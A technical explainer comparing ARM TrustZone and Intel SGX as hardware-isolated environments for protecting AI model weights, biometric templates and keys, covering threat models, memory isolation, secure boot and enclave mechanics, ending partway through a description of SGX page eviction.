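# Trusted execution environments for protecting AI models and data: ARM TrustZone and Intel SGX compared

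## What a trusted execution environment is and what it protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data out of reach of the rest of the system, including the operating system. ARM TrustZone and Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are two of the best-known designs. TrustZone divides a whole chip into two states, a normal world that runs the ordinary operating system and a secure world that runs protected software. With SGX, a program sets aside a region of its own memory, called an enclave, and the processor encrypts that region and blocks all other software from accessing it. TrustZone is mostly used on phones, where it protects fingerprints, faces and payment credentials. SGX is now used on servers, where the secrets are more often customer records or the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in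 training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

### How a computer keeps programs apart

Ordinary processors already isolate programs from one another, by means of privilege levels and page tables.

Software runs in layers, and the lower layers have more privilege. Applications are at the top. Beneath them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and decides which program runs next. Beneath the kernel, a server that hosts several customers usually has a hypervisor, which divides the machine into virtual machines, each with its own kernel. On Intel processors, applications run in ring 3 and the kernel in ring 0, and engineers nickname the hypervisor's level ring -1.

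Page tables keep applications' memory separate. An application uses only virtual addresses, which the processor translates through a table that maps blocks of virtual memory, commonly 4 kilobytes each, to blocks of physical memory. A game and a banking app can use the same virtual address, but their tables map it to different physical memory. The game cannot address the banking app's memory because the game's table has no entry for it. The game also cannot add an entry, because the processor lets only privileged code edit the tables.

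That privileged code is the kernel, so the protection does not stop the kernel from reading an app's memory. Suppose the banking app holds a customer's face data in memory. The kernel can look up the physical block in the app's table, add an entry for the same block to its own table, and read the bytes. The processor allows this, and kernels routinely do such things to load files into programs or move idle memory to disk. The kernel can also read the app's data in the processor's registers, because when an interrupt stops the app, the kernel takes over with the app's values still in them. A hypervisor has the same power over the kernels above it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one in which a lower layer has full visibility of the processes above it and full control over them.

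Encryption closes part of this gap. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (under processing). Standard encryption protects the first two well. A fraud-detection model, for example, can be stored on disk as ciphertext and sent to a server over an encrypted connection. But an ordinary program has to decrypt the weights into main memory before it can compute with them, and the decryption key has to be there too. From then until the program ends, whoever controls the kernel can copy both. On rented servers, ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, says that the cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, whatever they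 encrypt on disk.

### What a TEE promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by three properties: data confidentiality, meaning unauthorized parties cannot view data in use inside it; data integrity, meaning they cannot add, remove or alter that data; and code integrity, meaning they cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs there. Unauthorized parties can include other applications, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the machine's owner and anyone with physical access to it. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of each property, not an absolute guarantee.

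Integrity means that the output is what this program computes from this input, which Allen and colleagues write as Output = Program(Input). Secrecy depends on integrity, though integrity is easy to undervalue by comparison. If someone replaces the program with one that forwards every question to an insurance company, even a perfectly private channel to that program won't keep the questions secret.

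The three required properties do not include secrecy of the code. Some TEEs offer it, but ANSSI points out that the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from. A developer who wants to hide an algorithm can start with a small public loader, which then fetches the rest in encrypted form. This restriction matters less for AI models, because their weights are data and can be loaded after the public program starts.

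Definitions of a TEE differ on whether it must support remote attestation, which matters for comparing TrustZone with SGX. Allen and colleagues give a TEE two main properties, isolation and remote attestation, which is signed evidence that lets a distant party check what code the hardware is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats attestation as optional for a TEE and requires it only for "confidential computing", its term for protecting data in use inside an attested, hardware-based TEE. GlobalPlatform, which sets the phone industry's TEE standards, describes a TEE in *Introduction to Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) as a secure area of the main processor that runs authorized programs, called trusted applications, and protects them against software attacks from the ordinary operating system. TrustZone fits that description, but ANSSI leaves it out of its analysis of confidential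 computing because TrustZone does not itself provide remote attestation. The broader definition of a TEE, centered on isolation, covers both TrustZone and SGX.

Even a chip with attestation is only a starting point. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns that confidential computing is not a single security control and that its benefits grow as developers build it further into their systems.

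### What a TEE does not promise

A TEE does not guarantee availability. The ordinary operating system or the hypervisor generally still controls when protected code runs, and can stop it from running. The Confidential Computing Consortium places denial-of-service attacks outside the threat model of current hardware TEEs. Such attacks can do more than cause an outage. If a bank lets payments through whenever its fraud model fails to respond, an attacker can get fraudulent payments approved by stopping the model, without tampering with it.

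Nor does isolation make the protected code correct: a trusted application with a bug will leak its secrets from inside.

A TEE also does not guarantee that its inputs are accurate. Allen and colleagues give the example of a protected program that fetches a weather report from a named website. The hardware can help show that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, a fraud model in a flawless TEE will give a worthless score if the software that feeds it has changed the payment amount.

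The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. Being "trusted" in this sense doesn't imply quality, so even a badly written driver belongs to the TCB if a fault in it can undo the protection. According to ANSSI, the TCB on an ordinary cloud server includes the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and everything in the customer's own virtual machine. A TEE aims to remove the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor from the TCB, leaving the processor, its firmware and the code inside the TEE.

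### Three neighbouring technologies

A trusted platform module (TPM) holds keys and signs or encrypts with them. It cannot run arbitrary programs, so it could protect the key to a fraud model but could not run the model. A secure element, such as the chip in a payment card, can run small programs on separate hardware hardened against physical attack, but it is very slow and has very little memory. GlobalPlatform (2015) places the TEE between the ordinary operating system and the secure element, describing it as safer than the operating system, free of the secure element's constraints, and well suited to working alongside one.

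Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on data while they remain encrypted, so the server never has the unencrypted data. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates its computation speed as low, compared with medium to high for a TEE, and notes that by itself it cannot prove that the server carried out the right operations. However, the comparison does not specify an attacker, and the ranking of the two methods depends on which attacker is assumed. Someone who taps the server's memory under homomorphic encryption gets only ciphertext, and the server never had the key. A TEE decrypts the data inside the processor, so their secrecy depends on the security of that processor.

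### A bank login and the assets behind it

A bank customer opens her bank's app to send money and looks at her phone. The camera takes an image, a neural network on the phone turns it into a list of numbers, and software compares the list with a biometric template, the stored numerical description of her face. If the two are close enough, the phone uses a secret key to sign a login message to the bank. She then enters the payment, and the bank passes the details to a fraud model on a server rented from a cloud provider. The model returns a score, and the bank releases or holds the payment.

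In *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques for AI, Oualha (2025) writes a typical model as a function f(x, θ), where x is the input, θ is the weights set by training, and the function's value is the output. The full list of things to protect is the input, the weights, the output, the template and the keys.

| Asset | In the bank example | If an attacker reads it | If an attacker alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
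| User's input | Camera image on the phone, payment details on the server | The customer's face or spending is exposed | An old recording passes for a live face, or a fraudulent payment looks normal |
| Biometric template | On the phone | It may help in forging a face, and the customer cannot get a new one | The attacker's own face opens the account |
| Model weights | Fraud model on the server, face model on the phone | A fraudster can rehearse payments against a private copy | The model lets chosen payments through |
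| Output | Match result on the phone, fraud score on the server | The bank's suspicions become known | A payment that the bank should hold goes out |
| Keys | At both ends | The attacker can sign in as the customer or decrypt the other assets | Data go out encrypted to the attacker |

Which of the two columns of harm matters more depends on the asset. An attacker gains little from reading a match result, which is a single yes or no, but a great deal from changing it. With the fraud model's weights, the bank probably fears copying most, because a copy is permanent and leaves no trace in the original.

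A TEE does not prevent model stealing. Oualha describes this attack, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and works out its parameters from the answers. Each answer leaves the TEE legitimately, so a separate mechanism has to limit who can query the model and how often.

### Four attackers

What a TEE is worth depends on who is attacking, and four attackers cover most of the ground.

A malicious app has only the privileges of an application. On a phone, it is a program the customer installed by mistake, and on a rented server, it is another customer's workload on the same machine. Page tables and virtual machines already stop it in principle. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against other tenants and recommends hardware protection as an extra layer in case their isolation has a flaw.

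A malicious app that exploits a flaw in the operating system can take control of it. The attacker can then read and write all ordinary memory and decide what runs and when. TrustZone and SGX are both designed to defend against this attacker.

A dishonest server administrator has the same powers without having to break in, and can also alter a program before it starts, choose which machine it runs on, and repeat an attack for weeks. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection currently available against an administrator, but judges it not secure enough against one who mounts targeted, active attacks. On this advice, a bank that fears such attacks from its cloud provider should find a provider it trusts or run its own machines.

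Someone with physical access can attach equipment to the hardware, and how much of this a TEE should withstand is disputed. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks as within scope, including monitoring of the bus, the wiring that carries data between components. It excludes invasive work such as probing a chip under an electron microscope, and concedes that vendors draw some of the lines differently. Intel treats attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, as out of scope for its products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position after researchers used an interposer to read encrypted memory traffic. A buyer has to go by the chip maker's statement, because the consortium's definition does not describe the product.

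On the phone in the bank example, the malicious app and the compromised operating system matter most. A phone has no server administrator. Physical access also matters because phones get lost or stolen, but a thief gets only one customer's template and keys. The rented server faces all four attackers. The administrator and the person in the machine room matter more there because they work there every day and one successful attack exposes the whole fraud model and every customer's payments.

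Neither design defends against a fifth party, the manufacturer. Allen and colleagues observe that nothing in the technical design prevents a chip maker from colluding with a spy agency to vouch for a fake TEE. Both ends of the example depend on trusting the companies that make the chips.

### From 2004 to the present

TrustZone is about a decade older than SGX. ARM began adding it to its application processors, the main chips in phones, in 2004. According to ANSSI, a mobile industry group called the Open Mobile Terminal Platform gave the first formal description of a TEE in 2006, and GlobalPlatform took over the specifications in 2010.

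Intel published the design of SGX in 2013 and shipped it in 2015 in its sixth-generation Core processors for personal computers. Intel intended some of its early uses for consumers, such as copy protection for films. It dropped SGX from its Core chips with the 11th and 12th generations, so licensed software could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on new computers with those chips.

By then SGX was moving to servers. The Xeon E-2100, a small server chip, had supported it since 2018, and Intel added it to its main server line in 2021 with the processors code-named Ice Lake. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reported before the launch that these processors would allow larger enclaves, which matters for AI models because of their size. SGX remains a server technology, but Intel now plans to end it after the coming Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids.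 Support for existing machines will continue into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

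## TrustZone: two worlds on one processor core

*Building a Secure System using TrustZone Technology* (Arm, 2008) describes each physical processor core as two virtual cores, one for the normal (non-secure) world and one for the secure world, that share the hardware in time slices. This saves the chip area and power that a separate security processor would need.

### The NS bit and the exception levels

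The non-secure (NS) bit determines which world a core is in. It is 1 in the normal world and 0 in the secure world, and is stored in a control register that normal-world software cannot access.

Each world has its own privilege levels, which Arm calls exception levels. A higher number means more privilege, the reverse of Intel's rings.

| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Apps | Trusted applications |
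| EL1 | Operating system kernel | Trusted OS |
| EL2 | Hypervisor, if there is one | Partition manager, on some newer chips |
| EL3 | None | Secure monitor |

EL3 is always secure, whatever the value of the NS bit. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), every change of world, in either direction, must pass through EL3. The software that runs there is the secure monitor, and its main job is to make the switch safely.

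The two worlds use the same registers, the small storage slots a core computes with. The monitor therefore saves the values of the world it is leaving, loads those of the world it is entering, changes the NS bit and returns. If it failed to replace a register that held part of a signing key, the normal kernel could read that part after the switch. The hardware keeps two copies of only a few registers, such as one that controls which interrupts can pause running code. Older Armv7 chips kept two copies of most system registers, but the two worlds still shared the general-purpose registers.

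On those older chips, privileged secure software outside the monitor could also change the NS bit. Arm advised against it, because the core would enter the normal world immediately, with secure instructions still in progress and secure data still in the registers. According to Arm, a switch took about 1,200 clock cycles with a simple monitor on the Cortex-A8, a phone processor of the time, so two switches took about 4 microseconds at 600 MHz.

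### How the security state leaves the core

The core labels every memory access as secure or non-secure. Most secrets are in memory, so the NS bit would be of little use if it affected only the core.

The processor first labels a memory access as secure or non-secure during address translation. Each world has its own page tables, and there are two physical address spaces, so address 0x8000 in the secure space and address 0x8000 in the non-secure space count as different locations. Pinto and Santos (2019), in *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*, call the NS bit a 33rd address bit for this reason, since the original chips had 32-bit addresses. Normal-world software can produce only non-secure accesses. Secure-world software can produce both kinds, and chooses between them with a field in each page-table entry. The secure world can therefore read the normal world's memory, but not vice versa.

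The caches, which hold copies of recently used memory close to the core, contain data from both worlds. Each entry has a tag that includes its address space, so a normal-world lookup never matches a secure entry, and the core doesn't have to empty its caches at every switch. The worlds still share cache space and can push out each other's entries, which makes some side channels possible.

When an access goes out to the rest of the chip, a bus signal carries the label, again 0 for secure and 1 for non-secure. The receiving hardware, or the interconnect that joins the components, then allows or refuses the access.

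Graphics processors also use the bus to read and write memory, as do DMA controllers, which copy data without involving the processor core. Many of these components have no built-in support for TrustZone. A chip designer can wire such a component permanently to one world, let secure software assign it a world at boot, or put a memory management unit in front of it that applies the label page by page. A mistake here can defeat TrustZone's protection. For example, if a DMA controller can make secure accesses and the normal kernel can program it without restriction, the kernel can have it copy secrets into ordinary memory.

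### Dividing memory and devices

A phone usually has one set of main memory chips for both worlds, because two sets would cost more. The TrustZone address space controller (TZASC) divides this memory into regions and checks the label on each access. Only secure software can program it. Microchip's *Filters* describes one version, Arm's TZC-400, in which the normal world cannot access a region by default, but secure software can set one bit to permit non-secure reads and another to permit non-secure writes. The controller does not encrypt anything, so secure data is stored in the memory chips as plaintext.

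The TZC-400 supports only up to nine regions, and they are fairly coarse, with a minimum size of 32 kilobytes according to *A Comparison Study of Arm TrustZone and CCA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Secure software can move the boundaries while the phone is running, but this may take memory that the normal world is using. In practice the division stays as it was at boot, so a trusted application that suddenly needs room for a large AI model can't count on getting it.

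The TrustZone protection controller (TZPC) does a similar job for peripherals, such as keypads and timers. It has three registers with eight usable bits each, so it can assign at most 24 devices. Secure software can change an assignment at any time. Arm gives the example of a keypad that belongs to the secure world only while the user types a passcode, so that malware in the normal kernel cannot read the keystrokes.

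A secure device also needs secure interrupts. Interrupts are signals that hardware sends when it needs the processor to handle an event. The interrupt controller assigns each one to a world and prevents normal-world software from changing the settings of secure ones. If someone presses a key on the secure keypad while Android is running, the core can go straight to the monitor, which switches worlds so that secure software can handle the key press. Normal-world software can use only the lower half of the priority range, so it cannot delay a secure interrupt by flooding the core with its own interrupts.

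A chip advertised as having TrustZone may not provide all this. Pinto and Santos point out that the TZASC and TZPC are optional, and one Arm development platform, the Versatile Express, could not divide its main memory at all. In *el3 secure memory access from lower exception levels*, Nagal (2024) asked a developers' mailing list whether a hypervisor could read the monitor's memory by mapping that memory in its own page tables. Soby Mathew, an engineer at Arm, replied that the monitor's page tables could not prevent this, and that chips of that generation needed a TrustZone controller or a similar filter to protect the memory. Another participant wrote that Raspberry Pi boards have no such filter. These boards can run secure-world software, but they cannot protect it from the normal kernel.

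### When the normal kernel reads a secure address

Suppose malware has taken over a phone's kernel and has the physical address of a bank key in secure memory. It adds that address to its own page table, as it would to read another app's memory. It can set the field that marks the entry as secure, but the core ignores that field in the normal world and labels the access non-secure. The cache may hold a copy of the key, but that copy is tagged secure, so the non-secure lookup misses. The request then goes to main memory, and the TZASC blocks it because it is labeled non-secure and the region is secure.

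The controller's response to the kernel depends on how secure software has configured it. Microchip's *Denied Transaction* lists the possibilities for its chips. The controller always replaces the data with zeros and discards attempted writes. It can report success, which gives the kernel no direct sign that the access was denied, or return an error as though no memory existed at that address. In either case, it can also send an interrupt to alert the trusted OS.

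A kernel can also trigger the same error by accident. Processors speculatively fetch data that a program may not need, and such a fetch may access a secure address that no program requested. Mathew therefore advised in Nagal's thread that the normal world should leave secure memory out of its page tables.

### One call from an app to a trusted application

Since the normal world can't reach into the secure world, it has to ask for what it wants. Take a banking app that needs a signature on a payment message, with a key that only a trusted application can use. On a typical phone the call goes as follows:

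1. The app calls a library, which writes the request into shared memory. This has to be non-secure memory, because the app can't reach any other kind.
2. The library calls a driver in the normal kernel. Apps cannot enter the secure world themselves, because the instruction for doing so does not work at EL0.
3. The driver tells the trusted OS where the request is. It can't use a virtual address for this, because the two worlds have different page tables. It then executes the secure monitor call (SMC) instruction.
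4. The core jumps to the monitor at EL3. The monitor handles some calls itself, such as a request to power down a core. This one is for the trusted OS, so the monitor saves the normal world's registers, changes the NS bit and enters the secure world.
5. The trusted OS finds the right trusted application, loads it if necessary, and gives it access to the shared memory.
6. The trusted application reads the message, signs it and writes the signature to the shared memory. The key stays in secure memory.
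7. The trusted OS makes an SMC of its own. The monitor restores the normal world's registers, and the driver and library pass the signature back to the app.

If an interrupt for the normal world arrives during step 6, OP-TEE, an open-source trusted OS, suspends the call and returns to the normal world, which can resume it later. A hostile kernel can leave the call suspended forever. Arm accepts this in the usual design, on the grounds that blocking a service does not leak information.

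A more serious problem is that the request travels through memory that the normal kernel controls. Malware in that kernel can change the payee before step 3, and the trusted application will receive a well-formed request to pay the attacker. The malware can also change the message after the trusted application checks it but before the application signs it, unless the application first copies the message into secure memory. Arm's guide makes the secure side responsible for authenticating requests but offers no single method, because the right check depends on the service.

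For payments, Arm proposed having the user approve each transaction through the secure world. Its paper describes a hypothetical phone whose display controller lays a secure image over whatever the normal world is showing. The trusted application shows the real payee and amount in that image, and the user approves them by entering a passcode on the secure keypad. Without a safeguard like this, TrustZone stops malware from copying the bank's key, but malware can still cause the key to be used.

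### Secure boot

All of this depends on having the right software in the secure world from the start. A TrustZone core boots in the secure world, so the device maker's code can set up the protections before the normal operating system starts.

That code starts in read-only memory inside the chip, which an attacker cannot rewrite. It loads the next stage from flash storage and checks its signature with the maker's public key. The key is not secret, so it can also be in ordinary storage. To prevent anyone from swapping it for another, the chip holds a hash of the key, typically 256 bits long, in fuses that the maker sets once at the factory. The second stage then checks and loads the trusted OS and the first normal-world software. Because each stage checks the next, a flaw in an early stage undermines everything after it.

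An attacker could install an old version of the firmware that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. As the defense, Arm describes a counter that can only go up. The device raises the counter with each update and refuses firmware with a lower number.

The phone usually can't boot if the second stage fails its check, but if only the normal operating system fails, the maker may let it run and withhold services such as playback of protected films. Makers also have to close the hardware debugging port, which could otherwise expose the secure world. The chip has separate debug controls for the two worlds, and a maker can blow a fuse to disable secure debugging permanently.

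### The software in the secure world

The secure world can be as simple as a library that handles one request at a time, but phones generally have a full trusted OS that runs trusted applications. OP-TEE is the best-known open-source trusted OS, and proprietary ones include Qualcomm's QSEE and Trustonic's Kinibi. In *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-Assisted TEE Systems*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate of 1.7 billion devices running Kinibi, most of them made by Samsung. They examined these three systems and two others, from Huawei and Nvidia, and found that all but Qualcomm's used a monitor based on Arm's open-source reference code, while Qualcomm had written its own.

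On a conventional TrustZone chip, the trusted OS can reprogram the TZASC, as Huang and colleagues note, so an attacker who takes over the trusted OS can remove the memory barrier. The TZASC also doesn't protect the monitor from the trusted OS, because both make secure accesses.

Armv8.4 added an optional hypervisor level inside the secure world. Arm had at first seen no need for virtual machines there. But some trusted services worked only with a particular trusted OS, so a device that needed several services might have to run several trusted OSes. Arm also wanted to move some firmware out of EL3, where a bug does the most harm. The software at the new level, called a secure partition manager, puts each trusted OS or piece of firmware in its own partition and uses a second set of page tables to limit what each partition can reach.

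Arm's microcontrollers, the small Cortex-M chips in devices such as sensors, have a version of TrustZone with the same two worlds but no monitor. Pinto and Santos explain that the core is in the secure state when it runs code from secure memory, and in the non-secure state otherwise. Non-secure code can enter the secure world only at a special "secure gateway" instruction in a region of memory set aside for these entry points. Restricting the instruction to that region stops an attacker from jumping to data that happens to have the same value. If a non-secure interrupt arrives while secure code is running, the hardware saves the secure registers and erases them before the non-secure handler runs. Switching is much faster because it doesn't go through monitor software.

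### Shielding one trusted application from another

Suppose a phone's secure world holds a bank's payment application and a film studio's copy-protection application. The bank has no reason to trust the studio's programmers, but the NS bit is 0 for both applications, so their memory accesses carry the same label and the TZASC can't distinguish between them.

The trusted OS separates tasks in the Secure world by giving each one its own page tables, just as an ordinary kernel does for apps. According to Arm's paper, tasks from different companies can run together without trusting each other "provided that the Secure world kernel software is correctly implemented".

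That condition failed on Qualcomm's system. Cerdeira and colleagues describe how the security researcher Gal Beniamini took over Widevine, a trusted application that protects films, by sending it malformed input. A second flaw, in the trusted OS's handling of requests from its own applications, then let Widevine write to the trusted OS's memory and take control of the OS. An attacker could then extract other trusted applications' keys. Qualcomm's system also let any trusted application map the normal world's memory, so a hijacked Widevine could take over Android without attacking the trusted OS.

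A partition manager would help isolate the bank from the studio if each had its own trusted OS. If they share one, they rely on its page tables for that isolation. "Secure" in TrustZone means protected from the normal world, so the bank still depends on the trusted OS to protect it from other applications in the secure world.

### Installing a trusted application without the maker's signature

Suppose a developer has trained a face-recognition model and writes a trusted application to hold its weights and keep them from being copied off customers' phones. The instruction set allows this, but the trusted OS controls which applications can load, and the device maker decides which trusted OS the phone will boot.

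OP-TEE's rules are public, and its *Trusted Applications* explains that a trusted application can be stored in the normal world's file system, where the developer may well be able to put it. OP-TEE copies the file into secure memory and checks its signature before running it. The signature must come from the key for that build of OP-TEE, or from a subkey approved by the key's owner. A maker could give the developer a subkey without handing over the main key, and OP-TEE would restrict the developer's applications to their own range of identifiers so that they could not clash with another subkey holder's.

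Without the maker's cooperation, the developer could try to install a build of OP-TEE that contains a different key, but secure boot will reject the build because the maker has not signed it. The developer can do without that cooperation only if the maker forgot to replace the test key that OP-TEE uses by default to sign trusted applications. The private half of that key comes with the source code, so anyone, including an attacker, can sign a trusted application for that product.

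Device makers have reason to be strict, because a trusted application runs next to everyone else's secrets, and the Widevine case shows what a single bad one can do. But the policy has kept most outside developers away. Pinto and Santos recall that chip companies often demanded non-disclosure agreements before explaining their TrustZone hardware, and that some development boards started directly in the normal world, so developers could not put any code in the secure one. For nearly ten years, device makers used TrustZone mostly for their own proprietary services. App developers can now use some of these, such as Android's Keystore, which holds keys and signs with them on an app's behalf. Keystore is enough for the bank's login key, but the developer of the face model needs to run the model in the secure world, which Keystore does not allow.

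Cloud customers have the same problem on Arm servers. Huang and colleagues report that vendors' security concerns make it hard for customers to get their own code into the secure world, and that this is one reason Arm designed a separate architecture for the cloud.

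## SGX: a protected enclave inside an ordinary program

In SGX, a program asks the ordinary kernel to set up an enclave, and the processor then blocks the kernel from accessing the enclave's contents. SGX has no secure world or second operating system. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution* (McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, 2013) describes Intel's design as 17 new processor instructions, a new mode of execution and extra checks on memory access.

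The kernel still does its usual work, including managing the page tables, but the processor checks its actions and blocks any that would break the enclave's isolation. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas attribute much of SGX's complexity to the enclave's dependence on page tables that untrusted software manages.

An enclave works much like a shared library (a .dll file on Windows or a .so file on Linux), which a program loads and calls. The developer can put a whole application inside, or only the part that handles secrets. For a cloud service that processes medical images, Costan and Devadas suggest an enclave that decrypts each image, processes it and encrypts the result. The code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads can stay outside because it never has the key.

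Code in an enclave runs in ring 3, like its host program. It can read and write the host program's ordinary memory but has no kernel privileges. A cloud provider can therefore let customers run their own enclaves and still rely on the kernel to protect the machine from them.

### The enclave page cache and its map

When the machine starts, its firmware reserves a block of main memory for SGX. Most of the block is the enclave page cache (EPC), which holds the code and data of every enclave on the machine in 4-kilobyte pages. Despite its name, the EPC is in the ordinary memory chips, and the processor encrypts data before writing it there.

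Access checks, rather than that encryption, protect an enclave from other software on the same processor. Costan and Devadas point out that the encryption unit sits between the processor's caches and the memory chips, so the caches contain plaintext. A kernel that tries to read an EPC page gets a value with every bit set to 1, and the processor discards anything the kernel tries to write there. The processor also blocks DMA transfers and the graphics engine from the reserved memory.

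For these checks, the processor keeps a table called the enclave page cache map (EPCM), with one entry for each page. Software cannot access the table directly.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Valid | Whether the page is in use |
| Owner | The enclave that the page belongs to |
| Type | Ordinary code and data, or one of SGX's own control structures |
| Virtual address | The only address at which the enclave can use the page |
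| Permissions | Whether enclave code can read, write or execute the page |
| Blocked | Whether the kernel is moving the page out |

The kernel chooses which enclave gets each free page, and the processor records the choice in a table. If the kernel tries to give the same page to a second enclave, the attempt fails because the page's table entry is already marked valid. Each page belongs to only one enclave, so enclaves can't share protected memory and have to exchange data through ordinary memory.

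The kernel's page tables also contain permissions, and the EPCM can only add restrictions to them, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*. If the developer marks a page of the enclave read-only, the kernel cannot make it writable.

### The check on an address translation

SGX checks an address translation only before the processor adds it to the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent translations. The program can then reuse the translation at full speed, without a check on every memory access. The processor clears the enclave's translations from the TLB at every entry and exit, so other software cannot use them.

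For software outside an enclave, the check is brief. If the page table leads to SGX's reserved memory, the processor substitutes an address where no memory exists. For code inside an enclave, it translates the address with the kernel's page table as usual and then checks the result:

1. If the virtual address is outside the enclave's own range, the code is using the host program's memory. The processor allows this unless the physical address is in the reserved block, but it will not execute code from there.
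2. If the virtual address is inside the range, the physical address must be in the EPC.
3. The EPCM entry for that page must show an ordinary page that is not blocked.
4. The owner in the entry must be the enclave that is running.
5. The virtual address in the entry must match the one that the code used.

If a translation fails any of these tests, the processor raises a fault. Otherwise it applies the permissions from the EPCM and adds the translation to the TLB.

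### A kernel that remaps pages

The need for the fifth test is the least obvious. Costan and Devadas illustrate it with a program that runs a security check. If the check fails, the program calls an error procedure at virtual address 0x41000, and if the check passes, it calls a procedure at 0x42000 that discloses a secret.

A hostile kernel cannot alter either procedure, but without the fifth test it could edit the page table so that 0x41000 mapped to the physical page containing the disclosure procedure. The program would then disclose the secret after a failed check, even though its code was intact.

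SGX catches this because the EPCM entry for the disclosure page records the address 0x42000. The program used 0x41000, so the processor raises a fault. The kernel could instead point 0x41000 at ordinary memory containing its own code, but that page is not in the EPC and fails the second test. A page from another enclave, perhaps one the attacker wrote, fails the fourth test because it has a different owner.

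The kernel can still stop the program. It can also track which pages cause faults, which can reveal something about what the enclave is doing. These tests do not prevent this side channel.

### Building an enclave

The host program asks the kernel to build the enclave, because the instructions for doing so work only in ring 0. The kernel uses four of them:

1. ECREATE turns a free EPC page into a control structure for the new enclave. The structure records the enclave's address range and settings, including whether to allow debugging. A debugger can read and change most of an enclave's memory, so a finished product must have this setting off.
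2. EADD copies a page from ordinary memory into the EPC and fills in its EPCM entry. The kernel repeats this for every page.
3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of a page to the enclave's measurement, the hash that identifies what the kernel loaded. Measuring a whole page takes 16 of these instructions.
4. EINIT completes the measurement, compares it with the value that the developer signed, and opens the enclave for use. The kernel cannot use EADD on the enclave after this.

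The kernel can read everything it loads in these steps, so a bank would wait until they were complete, check the measurement, and then send its fraud model's weights in encrypted form.

On the first SGX chips, EINIT also required a token from a "launch enclave", a program from Intel that approved or rejected everyone else's enclaves. Costan and Devadas called this perhaps their most troubling finding. Intel's patents connected the requirement with a licensing scheme, and Costan and Devadas argued that it would let Intel pick winners and losers in industries that rely on cloud computing. Intel later added a way for a machine's owner to choose whose launch enclave the processor accepts.

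When the program no longer needs the enclave, the kernel frees its pages with EREMOVE. The instruction fails if any core is still running the enclave's code.

### Entry, exit and interrupts

The host program enters the enclave with the EENTER instruction and must name a thread control structure, a protected page that specifies where execution starts inside the enclave. This prevents the host program from choosing its own starting point and, for example, jumping past a password check. Only one core at a time can use each structure, so an enclave that runs eight threads at once needs eight of them.

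The EEXIT instruction returns from the enclave to the host program. It leaves most registers unchanged, so the enclave's code has to erase any secrets from them first. If the code leaves part of a key in a register, the host program and the kernel can read it.

The enclave's code has no chance to do this when an interrupt arrives, so the processor performs an asynchronous enclave exit (AEX). It saves the registers in an area inside the enclave, replaces their contents with harmless values and leaves enclave mode before the kernel's interrupt handler runs.

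When the handler finishes, it returns to a fixed address in the host program, where there is normally an ERESUME instruction. ERESUME restores the saved registers, and the enclave continues where it stopped. In SGX the processor saves and restores the registers, whereas in TrustZone monitor software has to do this correctly.

Resuming is not enough for some faults, such as a division by zero, because ERESUME will repeat the division and cause the same fault. McKeen and colleagues describe how the host program can instead use EENTER to run an error handler inside the enclave. The handler can try to fix the problem or report that the host program should shut the enclave down.

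### Why file and network operations leave the enclave

A bank might run its fraud model in an enclave on a rented server. The host program receives an encrypted payment from the network, puts it in ordinary memory and executes EENTER to pass control to the enclave. The enclave's code copies the payment into protected memory, decrypts it and runs the model. It then encrypts the score, writes it to ordinary memory and executes EEXIT to return control to the host program, which sends the encrypted score to the bank.

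The enclave cannot receive or send the messages itself. An ordinary program uses the network or a file by making a system call, which transfers control to the kernel. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) notes that SGX prohibits system calls inside an enclave and keeps all kernel code out. If the kernel could run in enclave mode, it could access the enclave's memory.

To read a file, the enclave's code writes a request to ordinary memory and exits the enclave. The host program makes the system call, stores the result in ordinary memory and enters the enclave again. Each such operation requires an exit and an entry, and the processor has to clear the enclave's cached address translations both times.

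The answer also comes from software that the enclave's developer has no reason to trust. A hostile kernel can supply an old version of the file, or report that it has saved data it actually discarded. Encryption hides a file's contents but does not by itself reveal that the copy is old.

Enclave code must also check that every address it receives from the host program refers to ordinary memory outside the enclave. Otherwise, the host program could supply an address inside the enclave as the place to write a result. The processor would allow the write because enclave code is making it, and the result could overwrite a key or a setting.

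### Moving pages to ordinary memory

The EPC is limited, and several enclaves may need it at once. The kernel can make room by moving pages to ordinary memory, and from there to disk. It does so in several steps, because a hostile kernel could otherwise use the move to tamper with the enclave:

1. The kernel marks the page as blocked with EBLOCK. The processor will not create new translations for it.
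2. Some cores may still have old translations in their TLBs. The kernel executes ETRACK, which makes the processor keep track of the cores that are running the enclave, and then interrupts those cores. Each one leaves the enclave and clears its translations.
3. The kernel executes EWB. The processor confirms that all those cores have left, encrypts the page, writes it to ordinary memory and frees its place in the EPC.
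4. When the enclave next uses the page, a fault occurs, and the kernel loads the page back with ELDU. The processor checks the page before accepting it.

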